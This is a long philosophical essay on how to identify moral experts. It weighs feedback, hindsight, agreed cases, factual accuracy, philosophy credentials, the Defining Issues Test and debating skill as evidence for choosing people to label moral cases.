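Decker and Groll's other example is the columnist Marilyn vos Savant. In 1990 she answered a puzzle about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. She said the contestant should switch to the remaining door. Many people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to say she was wrong, and the argument died down only after about 1,000 school experiments had shown she was right. Cosker-Rowland thinks vos Savant knew the answer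 before the experiments, because her critics hadn't answered her arguments and she could explain their mistake better than anyone could explain how she might have made one.

A moral philosopher working on a new question, such as drone strikes, might be in the same position. But Cosker-Rowland doubts that this kind of exception applies to ethics, because people may reason equally well about moral questions and still reach different conclusions. The developer would also find the exception hard to use. An applicant may know that nobody has answered her argument, but the staff would have to know the whole debate to confirm this.

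### Reasons to suspect one side

*McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King 2011) argues that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and that there is good reason to think it false. According to Sherman, one of King's examples is slavery. The abolitionists had no direct test of moral judgment, but they knew that many of their opponents had a lot of money at stake, and money distorts people's judgment about other things. McGrath accepts this example in her *Reply to King* (2011), then asks whether one side in any current controversy clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. King expects that such cases exist today, as they did in the past, but he doesn't name one.

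Sherman names two, same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women. He supports both and wants to show that his opponents are more likely to be mistaken than he is. He has studied ethics, he knows gay couples and women who do well in traditionally male jobs, and he has heard moving sermons on both subjects at a Unitarian church. But his opponents would say that all this has corrupted his judgment. He therefore proposes that you can claim an advantage over your opponents only under three conditions:

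- most people who have an opinion about it agree that it is an advantage;
- your opponents would probably admit that it is one if they thought about it;
- you can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

Sherman thinks that three advantages qualify: being willing to consider that you are wrong, not favouring a view just because it is established, and knowing about common errors of reasoning. He doesn't claim that most people on his side have them. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people oppose same-sex marriage and 400 support it, and that 30 of the opponents and 70 of the supporters have these advantages. Most supporters (330 of 400) then lack them, as do most opponents, but 70 of the 100 people who have them are supporters, which is all Sherman's argument needs.

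Cosker-Rowland's survey objects to all three advantages. Many supporters of equality are dogmatic about it too. If rejecting established views made someone more reliable, egoists and Nietzschean immoralists could claim the same advantage. And some evidence suggests that learning about one's biases doesn't reduce them. These are good objections, and Sherman calls his case tentative. But his conditions are useful even if his examples fail, because they describe a standard that opponents could accept before they knew which side it favoured. For instance, the developer could announce that it would drop any applicant who refused to consider an objection to one of their labels, a refusal few people would defend in someone they disagreed with.

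Four other possible checks don't seem to depend on disputed moral opinions: what happens to people who follow someone's advice, what later generations come to believe, cases that nearly everyone agrees about, and factual accuracy. Each could exclude some bad judges, but none can rank the better applicants on the developer's 200 cases.

### What happens to people who follow the advice

We could judge moral advisers by how their clients' lives go, much as we judge doctors by their patients' health. Suppose a man starts following an adviser's advice and his life clearly improves, although nothing else important has changed. If what we know about him makes the advice the likely cause, the improvement is some evidence that the advice was correct. If the same thing happens to most of the adviser's clients, the best explanation may be that she has moral knowledge. An observer needs some moral judgment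 to see that a life has improved, but only an elementary kind, so someone could use this feedback and still need the adviser's help with harder questions.

The method works best in a close-knit community, where neighbours know enough about one another's lives to notice such changes. It is little use for choosing people to label cases, since nobody in those cases acts on the labels. McGrath's interview mentions a version for whole societies, in which unrest is evidence of injustice. However, a society can also be quiet because people are afraid to complain.

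Feedback shows whether advice was good for the people we observe, not whether it was right. A planter in 1840 might have prospered by following advice to buy more slaves. We obviously should include the slaves' lives in the comparison, but the planter's adviser would have disagreed. Even people who agree about whose lives count may disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In the dementia case, even a happy year after treatment wouldn't answer the nurse's objection about the promise to the man's earlier self.

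Even where good advice tends to improve lives, the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose correct advice leads to a visible improvement in 60% of cases and incorrect advice in 40%. Then 58% of clients will improve if their adviser is right 90% of the time, and 52% will improve if their adviser is right 60% of the time. An observer would have to follow about 1,100 clients of each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Few moral advisers have that many clients, and other things usually affect their clients' lives too.

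Feedback is better at exposing very bad advisers. If a guru's followers keep ending up frightened, in debt and unable to leave, we don't need a large sample or a moral theory to stop recommending him. But becoming poorer isn't enough to condemn the advice, because someone who follows the aid worker's advice to give more to charity also becomes poorer.

### Whether later generations agree

Bentham called for moral concern for animals, and John Stuart Mill argued for the equality of women, long before most people agreed with them. We could score past thinkers by whether people later accepted their views, then look for living people who reason like those who scored well. McGrath has defended a version of this for individuals, much like Nguyen's case of the advisor who keeps changing the narrator's mind. Pierson and Gibert ask her whether it would also work for a whole society.

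Pierson points out that utilitarians were early supporters of animal welfare, prison reform, the abolition of slavery, women's rights and gay rights. McGrath agrees that this counts in favour of their view, and concedes that it lends some support to utilitarians who now want us to give more weight to future people. But she says we would have to compare their record with those of Kantians and virtue ethicists.

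Kant's record is mixed at best. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he classed all women as "passive" citizens, who may not vote, and condemned sex between people of the same sex as unnatural. Modern Kantians reject these opinions, often by appealing to Kant's own principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means, so his failures count against his judgment more than against his theory. The developer should care more about judgment because it would be hiring people, and even a brilliant moral theorist can evidently get important cases wrong.

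Hindsight judges past thinkers against our own moral opinions, so a thinker who scores well is one who agreed early with people like us. In the 1920s, when many educated people supported eugenics, the same method would have given high marks to its early advocates. Moral thinkers can also influence the opinions they are later judged by, whereas an astronomer can't cause an eclipse by predicting it. Bentham and Mill were influential writers, and some of their opinions may have become popular partly because they argued for them so well. Their success would then be weaker evidence that they were right, because it would partly reflect how persuasive they were.

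The list of successes is also less impressive than it looks. If 1,000 thinkers had each decided five moral disputes by tossing a coin, about 31 would have been right about all five, and those might be the ones we still read. The disputes on Pierson's list also weren't independent, since most were about extending rights or concern to a group that had been denied them. A thinker who always favoured extending them would have been right about most of the list, so the whole list may be little better evidence than a single success. We also learn little from it about the dementia case, where everyone already agrees that the patient matters.

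In his essay *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks for an approach to ethics that wouldn't embarrass us after much more moral progress. He favours one that is systematic, broadly utilitarian and concerned with all sentient beings. An obvious criticism is that predicting what future people will believe is different from finding out what is right, since future people may have worse values than ours. Karnofsky can avoid this criticism by counting only changes for the better, but he then needs a way to tell which changes those are. His three features may still be good ones, but we can't yet check them against the future.

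McGrath also doubts that successful reformers have much in common. Bentham reached his view of animals by reasoning abstractly that suffering matters and that animals suffer. But McGrath thinks opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s largely because people the public already loved came out as gay. Someone who changed their mind early for this reason might have no general talent for moral judgment.

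A selector can use hindsight most safely to judge individuals on matters that are now settled. The retired judge has presumably left decades of written rulings. If he repeatedly dismissed complaints that almost everyone now considers just, and can't say what he missed, the developer has a good reason to prefer someone else. The developer has no such evidence about a younger applicant, but she shouldn't get the job merely because she has had less time to make mistakes.

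### Cases that nearly everyone agrees about

The developer could also test applicants on cases where nearly everyone accepts the same answer, such as whether a nurse may steal from a sleeping patient. This comes closer than the other checks to meeting McGrath's requirement, since hardly anybody would dispute the answer key. It also fits the rest of her argument, in which she treats near-universal agreement as a reason to think a dissenter is wrong.

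Screening of this kind can be useful because a few agreed cases might reveal an applicant who knows all the facts in the developer's cases but has terrible values. Kieran Setiya imagines a community of people who are as intelligent and well informed as we are but who believe that we should brutally kill innocent people for the pleasure of the many. He thinks it would be absurd to become less sure of our own view because they disagree. Cosker-Rowland agrees in a survey, because people who share only our non-moral beliefs have given us no reason to think they are as reliable as we are about morality.

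Suppose the developer uses 40 agreed cases and accepts anyone who makes at most one mistake. An applicant who gets 80% of such cases right would pass only about once in 700 attempts, while one who gets 99% right would pass about 94% of the time. So the test would reliably exclude incompetent applicants. But it wouldn't rank the ten applicants, since nearly all of them would probably pass. A debating coach with no moral convictions could also pass easily, because he knows what answers people expect.

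Philosophers disagree about how much agreement on easy moral cases shows about people's reliability on hard ones. Adam Elga argues that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about related matters, such as whether human beings have souls, so neither side has to regard the other as equally reliable about abortion. The survey replies that both sides agree about slavery and about torturing innocent people, and that this is enough for them to treat each other as equals on the questions that divide them. That agreement is a reason for each side to take the other seriously, but condemning torture requires very little of the judgment needed to decide when a fetus has moral status. Agreement on easy cases is therefore weak evidence of equal skill at hard ones, just as two people who can both add may differ greatly at calculus.

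The answer key can also be wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, this test would have rejected abolitionists. Bentham would have failed a test in his own time if it had included questions about animals, though we now credit him for those views. A developer that used both checks would have to limit its agreed cases to ones it couldn't seriously imagine being wrong about. It should also let applicants explain unusual answers, though its staff would then have to judge the explanations.

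### Accuracy about facts

Nguyen doubts that ethics is linked to any field that outsiders can check, the way particle physics is linked to nuclear engineering. But moral verdicts do depend on facts. To decide whether the doctors may treat the man with dementia, an applicant may need to know how likely antibiotics are to cure him and how much distress the treatment causes. The developer could ask all ten applicants to estimate such things and compare their answers with medical records.

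A person who knows more of the relevant facts often deserves trust on a moral question. McGrath gives the example of a student who accepts a history professor's opinion about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each man did. Similarly, a hospital ethics consultant may give better verdicts on medical cases simply because she knows more about medicine.

Whether factual accuracy is good evidence of moral judgment depends partly on how we come to know moral truths. A review of McGrath's *Moral Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a view she calls "generic rationalism", which holds that we know the fundamental truths of morality without empirical evidence and need such evidence only to apply them. If this is correct, testing applicants' factual beliefs shows how well they can apply moral principles but not whether their principles are right. According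 to the review, McGrath's own position is more nuanced than a simple rejection of this view.

The history of slavery provides evidence on both sides. David Killoren argues that many people still found slavery acceptable though they had the same facts as its opponents. Sherman replies that false claims about race were widespread and helped support slavery in the American South. Both may be right, since correcting a false belief would have changed some people's minds but not others'.

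A factual test can even favour the wrong applicant. Suppose Anna gets the facts right in 95% of cases but weighs them correctly only 60% of the time, while Ben gets them right in 70% of cases and weighs them correctly 90% of the time. If each does no better than chance when the facts are wrong, Anna will give the right label in about 60% of cases and Ben in 78%, but a factual test would choose Anna. If the developer gave both the correct facts, Anna would still be right about 60% of the time, and Ben would be right 90% of the time.

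The developer should therefore give every applicant the same careful account of the facts, and it has less reason to hire people for what they already know. The staff can still use facts to identify a bad judge. If an applicant says that the man must have antibiotics because they will almost certainly save him, the staff can show her hospital figures suggesting that they probably won't. She may have a good reason to keep her verdict, but if she can't give one, her stated reason wasn't what led her to it.

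## What do philosophical training and academic credentials show?

Two of the developer's ten applicants are moral philosophers, and the developer can confirm their doctorates by emailing their universities. How well those doctorates predict the quality of the philosophers' labels depends on whether philosophical training improves moral judgment and whether universities test for good judgment when they award the degree.

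### Singer's and Lohmar's case for moral philosophers

In 1952 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong and no professional business telling people what to do. Peter Singer disagreed in a three-page article, *Moral experts* (1972). He didn't claim that philosophers have special information, only that they are better placed to work out an answer. Lohmar sums up the advantages that Singer lists in a later version of the argument:

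- they are better at understanding and evaluating the logic of arguments;
- they have a clearer grasp of moral concepts;
- they know more about moral theories and what those theories imply;
- they spend much more time thinking about moral questions.

R. G. Frey objected in 1978 that moral expertise depends on the verdicts people reach, regardless of the skills they use to reach them. Jamie Carlin Watson and Laura Guidry-Grimes, in their introduction to the 2018 collection *Moral Expertise*, illustrate the worry with creation science. Someone could study its concepts and methods for years, and reason carefully within it, without becoming useful for scientific decisions. Singer therefore needs a reason to think his four advantages lead to more accurate verdicts.

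Lohmar tries to supply one by starting with a person nobody minds deferring to, their own later self. His argument runs as follows:

1. We prepare for important moral decisions because we expect this to make our judgment more accurate.
2. The expectation is reasonable, so our later, better-prepared selves are more reliable than we are now about the question they have prepared for.
3. Moral philosophers spend at least as much time on moral questions in general as our later selves spend on that one question, and they have training that our later selves lack.
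4. So moral philosophers are more reliable about moral questions in general than the average person.

An obvious worry about the second step is that thinking hard might make people feel wiser without making them wiser. Lohmar answers that we can often say what was wrong with our first reaction, such as a factual mistake or a missed consideration. Even before we begin, we also expect thinking to improve our judgment, and we expect the same for other people.

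Lohmar then imagines turning an average person into a philosopher one step at a time. She is wondering how much she ought to give to charity, and she already knows everything philosophers know about what charities do, so any improvement must come from something else. She first gets some of her best hours each week to think about the question, though she finds new considerations more and more slowly. She then learns to read and evaluate the literature, including Singer's comparison between refusing to give and ignoring a drowning child, and the replies to it. Finally, she presents her view to people with the same training, who raise objections until she has a view that withstands them. Lohmar thinks each step should make her significantly more reliable.

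Most people would almost certainly benefit from this. But the argument compares philosophers with the average person, and the other eight applicants aren't average. The hospice nurse has spent years thinking about how dying people should be treated, and has seen what happened to them. The philosopher who wrote the standard book on the word "wrong" may have spent less time on tax avoidance than the economist. Niv's *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that people who understand moral problems better will also judge them better, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal when a philosopher has five minutes to label a case far from her own subject.

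The developer could also give the other applicants some of the philosophers' advantages. It could pay everyone to spend a day on each case and send them the best articles on both sides. The philosophers would still be better at evaluating those articles, but their lead should shrink.

### A bias that philosophers share

The weakest part of Lohmar's argument is its assumption that moral philosophers don't acquire a bias that cancels the benefit of their extra reflection and discussion. He grants that they probably have biases, as everyone does. But only a bias specific to moral philosophers and strong enough to outweigh that benefit would defeat his argument, and he thinks such a bias is unlikely. The most plausible candidate he considers is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It may distort philosophers' private thinking more than other people's,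 but he expects arguments with colleagues to correct it.

Lohmar is right that a bias removes philosophers' advantage over laypeople only if it is specific to philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that the way a problem is framed affects moral philosophers' judgments, but laypeople share this weakness.

His reply about colleagues is less convincing. A colleague can correct a philosopher's mistake only if the colleague doesn't make it too. Philosophers on either side of the abortion debate can easily find an opponent, but colleagues are poor at catching a false belief or oversight that nearly all philosophers share because of their training. One possible example, which Watson and Guidry-Grimes mention, is that philosophers discussing abortion usually concentrate on personhood, rights and moral standing, and hold other details fixed to test one idea at a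 time. In a hospital, the decision may also depend on the patient's capacity to decide, her family, her religion and the medical risks. If philosophers become used to ignoring such details, a reviewer with the same training may not notice when they are missing.

Such a bias could cancel the gain even if it affected only a minority of cases. Suppose the average person is right about 65% of the developer's cases, and training raises this to 75% for philosophers, except where a shared bias lowers it to 35%. If the bias affects 20 of the 200 cases, philosophers will still be right about 71% of them overall. If it affects 50, they will be right 65% of the time, the same as the average person, and if it affects 80, only 59% of the time.

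Nobody knows the real numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them without an answer key. Lohmar's argument therefore gives the developer a reason to expect somewhat better judgment from a philosopher than from an average person, but not to be confident of it. Because philosophers may share a bias, the developer also has a reason not to give them two of the three jobs, even if each is probably a good judge.

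### Archard's argument from common-sense morality

David Archard argued in 2011 that moral philosophers can't consistently claim to be moral experts. On his account, moral experts have knowledge that other people lack for making moral judgments. But philosophers think they must build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic moral maxims that ordinary people already know and live by. He concludes that, by their own standards, philosophers have no special knowledge of what is right. Watson and Guidry-Grimes contrast this with Christopher Cowley's argument that we are all ethical experts, so in effect nobody is.

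Archard's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can start from the same premises and differ greatly in what they can work out from them. Everyone who plays chess knows the rules, but most players can't see a checkmate ten moves ahead. In the dementia case, the developer's staff know that promises and a patient's present happiness both matter. They need help because the two conflict. Archard could reply that theory doesn't teach anyone how to weigh such considerations, but that claim about the effects of training doesn't follow from everyone knowing the maxims.

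John-Stewart Gordon's reply, *Moral philosophers are moral experts!* (2014), denies that philosophers are committed to respecting common-sense morality. Dale Miller similarly reads John Stuart Mill as holding that philosophers should criticize and improve common morality. Bentham did this when he argued for moral concern for animals.

Gordon's reply makes it more plausible that moral experts exist, but it also makes them harder to recognize. A novice can at least check whether a philosopher starts from maxims that the novice also accepts. If the philosopher rejects some of those maxims, the novice may be unable to tell whether the rejection is justified.

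### Does an expert need the correct moral theory?

Cholbi argued in 2018 that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct moral theory. On this view, if utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert must accept it and appeal to it when she gives advice.

Cholbi was responding to Dien Ho, who had compared ethics with physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, but people still accept that there are expert physicists. Ho infers that people can be moral experts without knowing which moral theory is true. Cholbi replies that physicists with different theories can still agree about what they will observe. The nearest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a case, and people consult moral experts mostly when they can't decide how to judge a case. He adds that a moral theory is supposed to explain why a verdict is right. If utilitarianism is true, it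 explains why doctors may sometimes agree to hasten a dying patient's death, so an adviser who doesn't know the theory doesn't know the reason.

If this is right, a doctorate in philosophy can't certify moral expertise in Cholbi's sense. Universities award doctorates to utilitarians, to Kantians and to philosophers who reject both theories, and at most one of these groups knows the correct theory. A certifying body would first have to find out which theory is correct, and the developer would then have to know that the body had got this right.

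Cholbi says novices can test a supposed expert, and should be suspicious if she contradicts herself, can't explain why she treats similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. He admits that supporters of rival theories may pass these tests equally well. Doctoral examiners look for much the same qualities, so the examination can exclude some confused people but can't show which of the remaining candidates has the true theory.

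But Cholbi's requirement is too strict for the developer's purposes. Rival theories often give the same verdict, so someone with a false theory could still label most cases correctly, and so could someone with no theory. Cholbi accepts that a skilled woodworker may not know the physics of wood, but says she must at least know general principles about how wood behaves. An experienced nurse, however, may know similar general principles about how to treat the dying.

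Cholbi makes a better point about showing one's expertise to others. Particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, deny that moral knowledge can be reduced to principles. Cholbi thinks that even if a particularist expert knew what was right, outsiders would struggle to decide how far to trust her, because she couldn't easily defend her advice by appealing to principles. The nurse may have this problem. If she judges well by noticing the details of each patient's situation, she may have little evidence of that skill to put on an application form.

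### What degrees and peer review certify

A doctoral examiner in philosophy assesses whether a thesis is original, well argued and informed about earlier work. She can pass it while rejecting its conclusion, and a journal's referee can recommend an article on the same terms. A journal could therefore publish two good articles, one arguing that the doctors may treat the man with dementia and the other that they may not, even though the philosophers who wrote them would give the case opposite labels. In medicine, by contrast, an examiner won't pass a student who recommends the wrong dose, however well the student argues for it.

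These credentials are therefore good evidence of ethics expertise, but they don't directly test anyone's verdicts. Watson and Guidry-Grimes report that Martin Hoffmann similarly concluded in 2012 that ethics experts can work out the logical structure of a difficult moral problem and the facts it depends on. But he denied that this gives them moral knowledge that other people lack, so he thinks we can use their analysis without accepting their verdicts.

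Eric Vogelstein takes a more favourable view of credentials. He argued in 2015 that bioethicists' moral opinions are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, although he thought this would be useful in only a limited range of cases. If he is right, a degree is indirect evidence of good judgment, because it shows that someone has skills that tend to produce better verdicts. Hoffmann and Vogelstein can agree that a degree is evidence of certain skills while disagreeing about how strongly those skills support the person's verdicts.

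Even if Vogelstein is right, the developer might learn little about a particular applicant from a degree. Suppose training raises accuracy by five percentage points on average, and accuracy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points among both trained and untrained people. A randomly chosen philosopher would then be a better judge than a randomly chosen non-philosopher about 64% of the time. The developer should prefer the philosopher if it knows nothing else about the two, but it would choose the worse judge in more than a third of such pairs.

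A hospital ethics consultant's position is also hard to interpret as a sign of moral expertise. Watson and Guidry-Grimes note that members of American ethics consultation services may have no formal training in ethics. In 1998 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the main professional body for consultants in the United States, warned against the idea that consultants have special standing in ethical decisions. Its 2011 guidelines allowed them to sometimes recommend a single course of action as the only ethically justified one. This gave consultants more freedom to offer verdicts, but it isn't evidence that their judgments had become more accurate.

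### Whom philosophers and the public trust

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, the survey that Bina and colleagues describe, covered 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience contribute to it. Those who credited philosophers with better judgment as well as better analysis commonly saw the two abilities as connected. Respondents' answers varied with their age, their public involvement, whether they worked in moral philosophy, and whether they belonged to the analytic tradition.

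*Liberal–democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* discusses William R. Smith's suggestion that philosophers who reject moral expertise do so because they think it conflicts with liberal-democratic values. Their reasons may therefore have nothing to do with how accurately people judge moral questions. Someone could consistently believe that some people judge moral questions better than others and that experts should have no special authority over other citizens.

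The public seems to look mostly outside philosophy for moral experts. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer began by asking 47 adults online which groups or professions they considered moral experts. Of the 116 answers, 39 named religious people or institutions, 24 named people in law enforcement, the courts or government, 19 named social workers, and only eight named philosophers. Participants rated a philosophy degree near the middle of a scale of importance, well below experience in moral decision-making and knowledge of human nature. Only 38% were sure that moral expertise was real, while 26% said it wasn't and 36% didn't know.

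In a larger study, Schmittat and Burgmer asked each of about 200 people to describe one kind of expert. People expected moral experts and philosophy experts to have similar levels of formal qualification, but they expected moral experts to have a more virtuous character and more concern for others. In another study, people divided 100 points between virtuous character and formal qualifications. On average, they gave character 58 points for a moral expert and 32 for a medical expert.

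The researchers also surveyed 27 judges at a conference in Germany, first telling them that laypeople had named judges as moral experts. On a scale from 1 to 9, the judges rated their agreement that they were moral experts at 3.6 on average. When they named possible moral experts themselves, 22 of their 50 answers were members of the clergy and six were philosophers.

These studies show whom people would consult, which matters if the developer wants the public to accept its choice, but they don't show who judges best. Schmittat and Burgmer also point out that some participants may have been thinking of someone who gives good advice and others of someone who behaves exceptionally well. If so, the high score for character may partly describe an admirable person rather than a reliable judge. The rabbi would probably do well in a public vote and the philosophers in a vote of their colleagues,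 but the developer would learn little from either result about how good their labels are.

### The Defining Issues Test

A psychological test might seem more objective than a degree or a vote. The best known is the Defining Issues Test, which the American psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. It draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. In the early stages, people think mainly about their own interests, and later about social approval, rules and the law. Some eventually reach "postconventional" reasoning, which appeals to principles that can be used to criticize the law itself.

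The original test has six stories. In one, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. The respondent says what Heinz should do, rates the importance of twelve considerations, and ranks the four most important. One consideration is whether the community's laws will be upheld, which counts as conventional. Another is which values should govern how people treat each other, which counts as postconventional. A few considerations sound impressive but mean nothing, and are included to catch people who choose whatever sounds most sophisticated.

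The best-known score, the P score, is based on the rankings. A postconventional consideration earns four points if the respondent ranks it first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. The score is the respondent's total as a percentage of the 60 points available across the six stories. Someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third in every story, and other kinds of consideration second and fourth, earns six of the ten points for each story and has a P score of 60.

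The respondent's verdict doesn't affect this score. If the hospice nurse thinks Heinz should steal the drug and the retired judge thinks he shouldn't, they will get the same P score as long as they rank the same kinds of considerations highly. So the developer can't use the test to find out which of them would label the case correctly, even if Kohlberg was right about how moral reasoning develops.

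Philosophy students did help to validate the test. Rest used doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science as an expert group, and they averaged about 65, compared with about 52 for law students, 40 for adults in general and 22 for junior high school students. It would be circular to trust the test because philosophers score well on it and then trust philosophers because they score well on it. But Rest and his colleagues also had evidence that avoids this circularity. Scores tend to rise as the same people get older and more educated, and people with higher scores understand complex moral arguments better. This suggests that the test measures a real kind of development in how people think about moral problems. It doesn't show that people who have developed further reach more accurate verdicts.

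The developer would also have to accept that postconventional considerations are the better ones before treating a high score as a sign of good judgment. A religious conservative might reject this because he thinks morality requires respect for authority and tradition. Nicholas Emler and colleagues reported in 1983 that right-wing and moderate students got higher scores when they answered as they thought a left-wing radical would. These students evidently understood the considerations that earn points but didn't normally rank them so highly. An applicant who knew which considerations earn points could raise his score without changing his moral judgments.

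A more varied group of experts would reduce the risk of building one moral outlook into a test. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian thinking, recruited experts in moral philosophy from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it. This mix suits a study of which moral views people hold, because supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can both report what they believe. If the developer asked the same experts to write an answer key for its 200 cases, they would probably disagree about many of the cases where the developer most needed an answer.

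## Does skill in argument show moral reliability?

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), the orator Gorgias says that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor couldn't. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly to become a city's physician, the orator would get the job.

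In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias to admit that an orator would be more convincing than a doctor about medicine only before a crowd, and only because the crowd is ignorant of medicine. So when the orator wins, a person who doesn't know medicine has persuaded an equally ignorant audience over someone who does. Socrates infers that an orator doesn't need to learn the truth about any subject, only a way to seem more knowledgeable than the experts to ignorant people.

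This doesn't show that persuasive people are usually wrong. Gorgias was presumably right, since he was persuading patients to do what a doctor had recommended, but he would have been just as persuasive if the doctor, his brother, had been a quack. The developer's staff are in the same position as the assembly when they interview the debating coach, who could defend either label in the dementia case for an hour.

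Socrates then asks whether the orator is equally ignorant of justice. Gorgias answers that he would teach justice to any pupil who didn't already know it. Socrates replies that anyone who has learned justice is just, so no orator would ever misuse rhetoric, although Gorgias has just said that some do. The reply is weak because it assumes that people who know what is right always do it. Without that assumption, Gorgias could say that his dishonest pupils know what is just and ignore it. But he would still need to give the assembly a way to tell the pupils who learned about justice from those who learned only how to talk about it.

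### Following an argument and watching a debate

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a listener reason to believe its conclusion. In "direct" justification, the listener can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In "indirect" justification, the listener can't see this but infers from the speaker's performance that she knows more than her opponent and so is more likely to be right.

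Suppose the hospice nurse argues that the doctors may not treat the man with dementia, because people sign such documents precisely to bind doctors after their own wishes have changed. If the staff can see for themselves that this is true and that it settles the case, they have direct justification for the conclusion and don't need to trust the nurse. The argument would have been just as good if the debating coach had read it out.

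Direct justification is hard to get when an argument rests on esoteric premises, which Goldman says novices can't check. In a technical subject, novices may not even understand the premises. Moral premises are usually easier to understand but no easier to check. Everyone on the staff understands the claim that a promise to a man's earlier self outweighs the pleasure he takes in his days now. The plain wording may even mislead them into thinking they can judge the claim because they understand it.

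Indirect justification relies on what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, which he distinguishes from "merely greater debating skill". In his example, one expert has an apparent rebuttal for every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never rebuts hers. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but he can see who keeps answering, and the best explanation may be that she has more information or uses it better. Goldman says this evidence isn't conclusive. He puts even less weight on speed and smoothness, since well-coached witnesses have both. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they did in the days of the sophists and still do in court.

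Grundmann rejects both the convincingness of a person's claims and dialectical superiority as tests laypeople can use to identify experts. Laypeople often have no opinion on a specialized claim, and when they do, whether they find it convincing isn't correlated with whether it is true. Many true scientific theories strike them as absurd. In a debate, a quack may raise as many objections as a real expert and answer objections as quickly. Only someone who is already an expert could count just the good objections and correct answers.

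His criticism is even stronger in ethics than in science. An astronomer who invents a rebuttal may be proved wrong by an observation. In a moral debate, someone can nearly always reply that the other side's example differs in an important way, or that its principle has exceptions, so the coach can easily answer every objection. Failing to answer is slightly more informative. If the economist has never thought about why a patient's earlier wishes might matter, a short debate will probably reveal it. But the retired judge might also fall silent because he sees that the objection is a good one.

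### How much a debate win is worth

By Bayes' rule, winning a debate is evidence of reliability only if reliable candidates win more often than the others. Suppose 1,000 candidates each debate once against an opponent from outside the group, and 200 of them (20%) are reliable moral judges. Reliable candidates win 60% of the time and the others 50%. There will be about 120 reliable winners and 400 unreliable ones, so winning raises a candidate's probability of being reliable only slightly, from 20% to about 23% (120 in 520).

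If unreliable candidates instead win 70% of the time, 560 of them win, and a winner's chance of being reliable falls to 120 in 680, or 18%. The developer would do better to hire someone who lost, since 25% of the losers are reliable.

In general, if *r* is the share of candidates who are reliable, *a* is the chance that a reliable candidate wins, and *b* is the chance that an unreliable one does, then

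P(reliable | win) = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

Winning an argument is evidence of moral reliability only if reliable people win more often than unreliable people do. Even if reliable people win most of their arguments, a win is not evidence of reliability when unreliable people win just as often.

There are reasons to expect either number to be larger. Someone who is right usually has more good arguments available, which raises *a*. But an honest candidate may decline to use an argument she thinks is bad, or may concede a point to her opponent, while someone who only wants to win will do neither. People can also practise debating much more effectively than moral judgment, because a competitive debater hears after every round whether he won. Schmittat and Burgmer point out that moral judgment lacks such accurate feedback, and that people are unlikely to become highly expert without it.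 Ten years of tournaments could therefore make the coach a far better debater without improving his moral judgment.

If every unreliable candidate wins exactly half of their debates, and the results are otherwise independent, a series of wins gradually becomes good evidence of reliability. But unreliable candidates probably differ in how well they debate. Suppose a quarter of them win 95% of the time and the rest win 35%. They still win 50% of their debates on average, but the table shows that a winning streak is now evidence against reliability.

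| Wins in a row | Chance of being reliable if all unreliable candidates debate equally well | Chance of being reliable if a quarter of them are brilliant debaters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 38% | 9% |

A single win slightly favours the reliable candidates in both columns, but in the last column, most of the people who win five times in a row are brilliant debaters with poor judgment. Holding more debates alone can't show which column describes the developer's applicants, because the developer would also need to know which of them are reliable.

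### Rationalization by skilled reasoners

The coach knows when he is defending a view he doesn't hold, but a sincere applicant can do something similar without knowing it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say that a person rationalizes when something largely unrelated to the truth, such as self-interest, makes her favour a conclusion and then biases how she looks for and assesses reasons. A philosopher who enjoys flying to conferences may look hard for flaws in the case against flying, find some, and honestly report that they convinced her.

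Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) think that rationalization probably pervades the moral thought of philosophers and moral psychologists as well as that of ordinary people. In a blog post, they argue that expertise doesn't seem to protect against it, partly because professional philosophers in one set of experiments defended judgments that the order of the questions had influenced. Careful introspection is unlikely to help, because rationalization is largely unconscious. In their next post, they compare rationalization to a crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity. They argue that ethics provides plenty of both, because people care about the answers and have many considerations to choose from.

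They also suggest that intelligent and well-trained people may rationalize more than others. This is plausible, because someone who is good at finding arguments will find them for bad conclusions too. Suppose one of the philosophers can impress the staff with an argument for 90% of correct labels and 80% of incorrect ones, while the hospice nurse can do so for 60% of correct labels and 20% of incorrect ones. If each has an even chance of having chosen the right label, an impressive argument raises the chance of being right to only 53% for the philosopher, but to 75% for the nurse. The staff should therefore give more weight to an impressive argument from the nurse, even though they would hear more of them from the philosopher.

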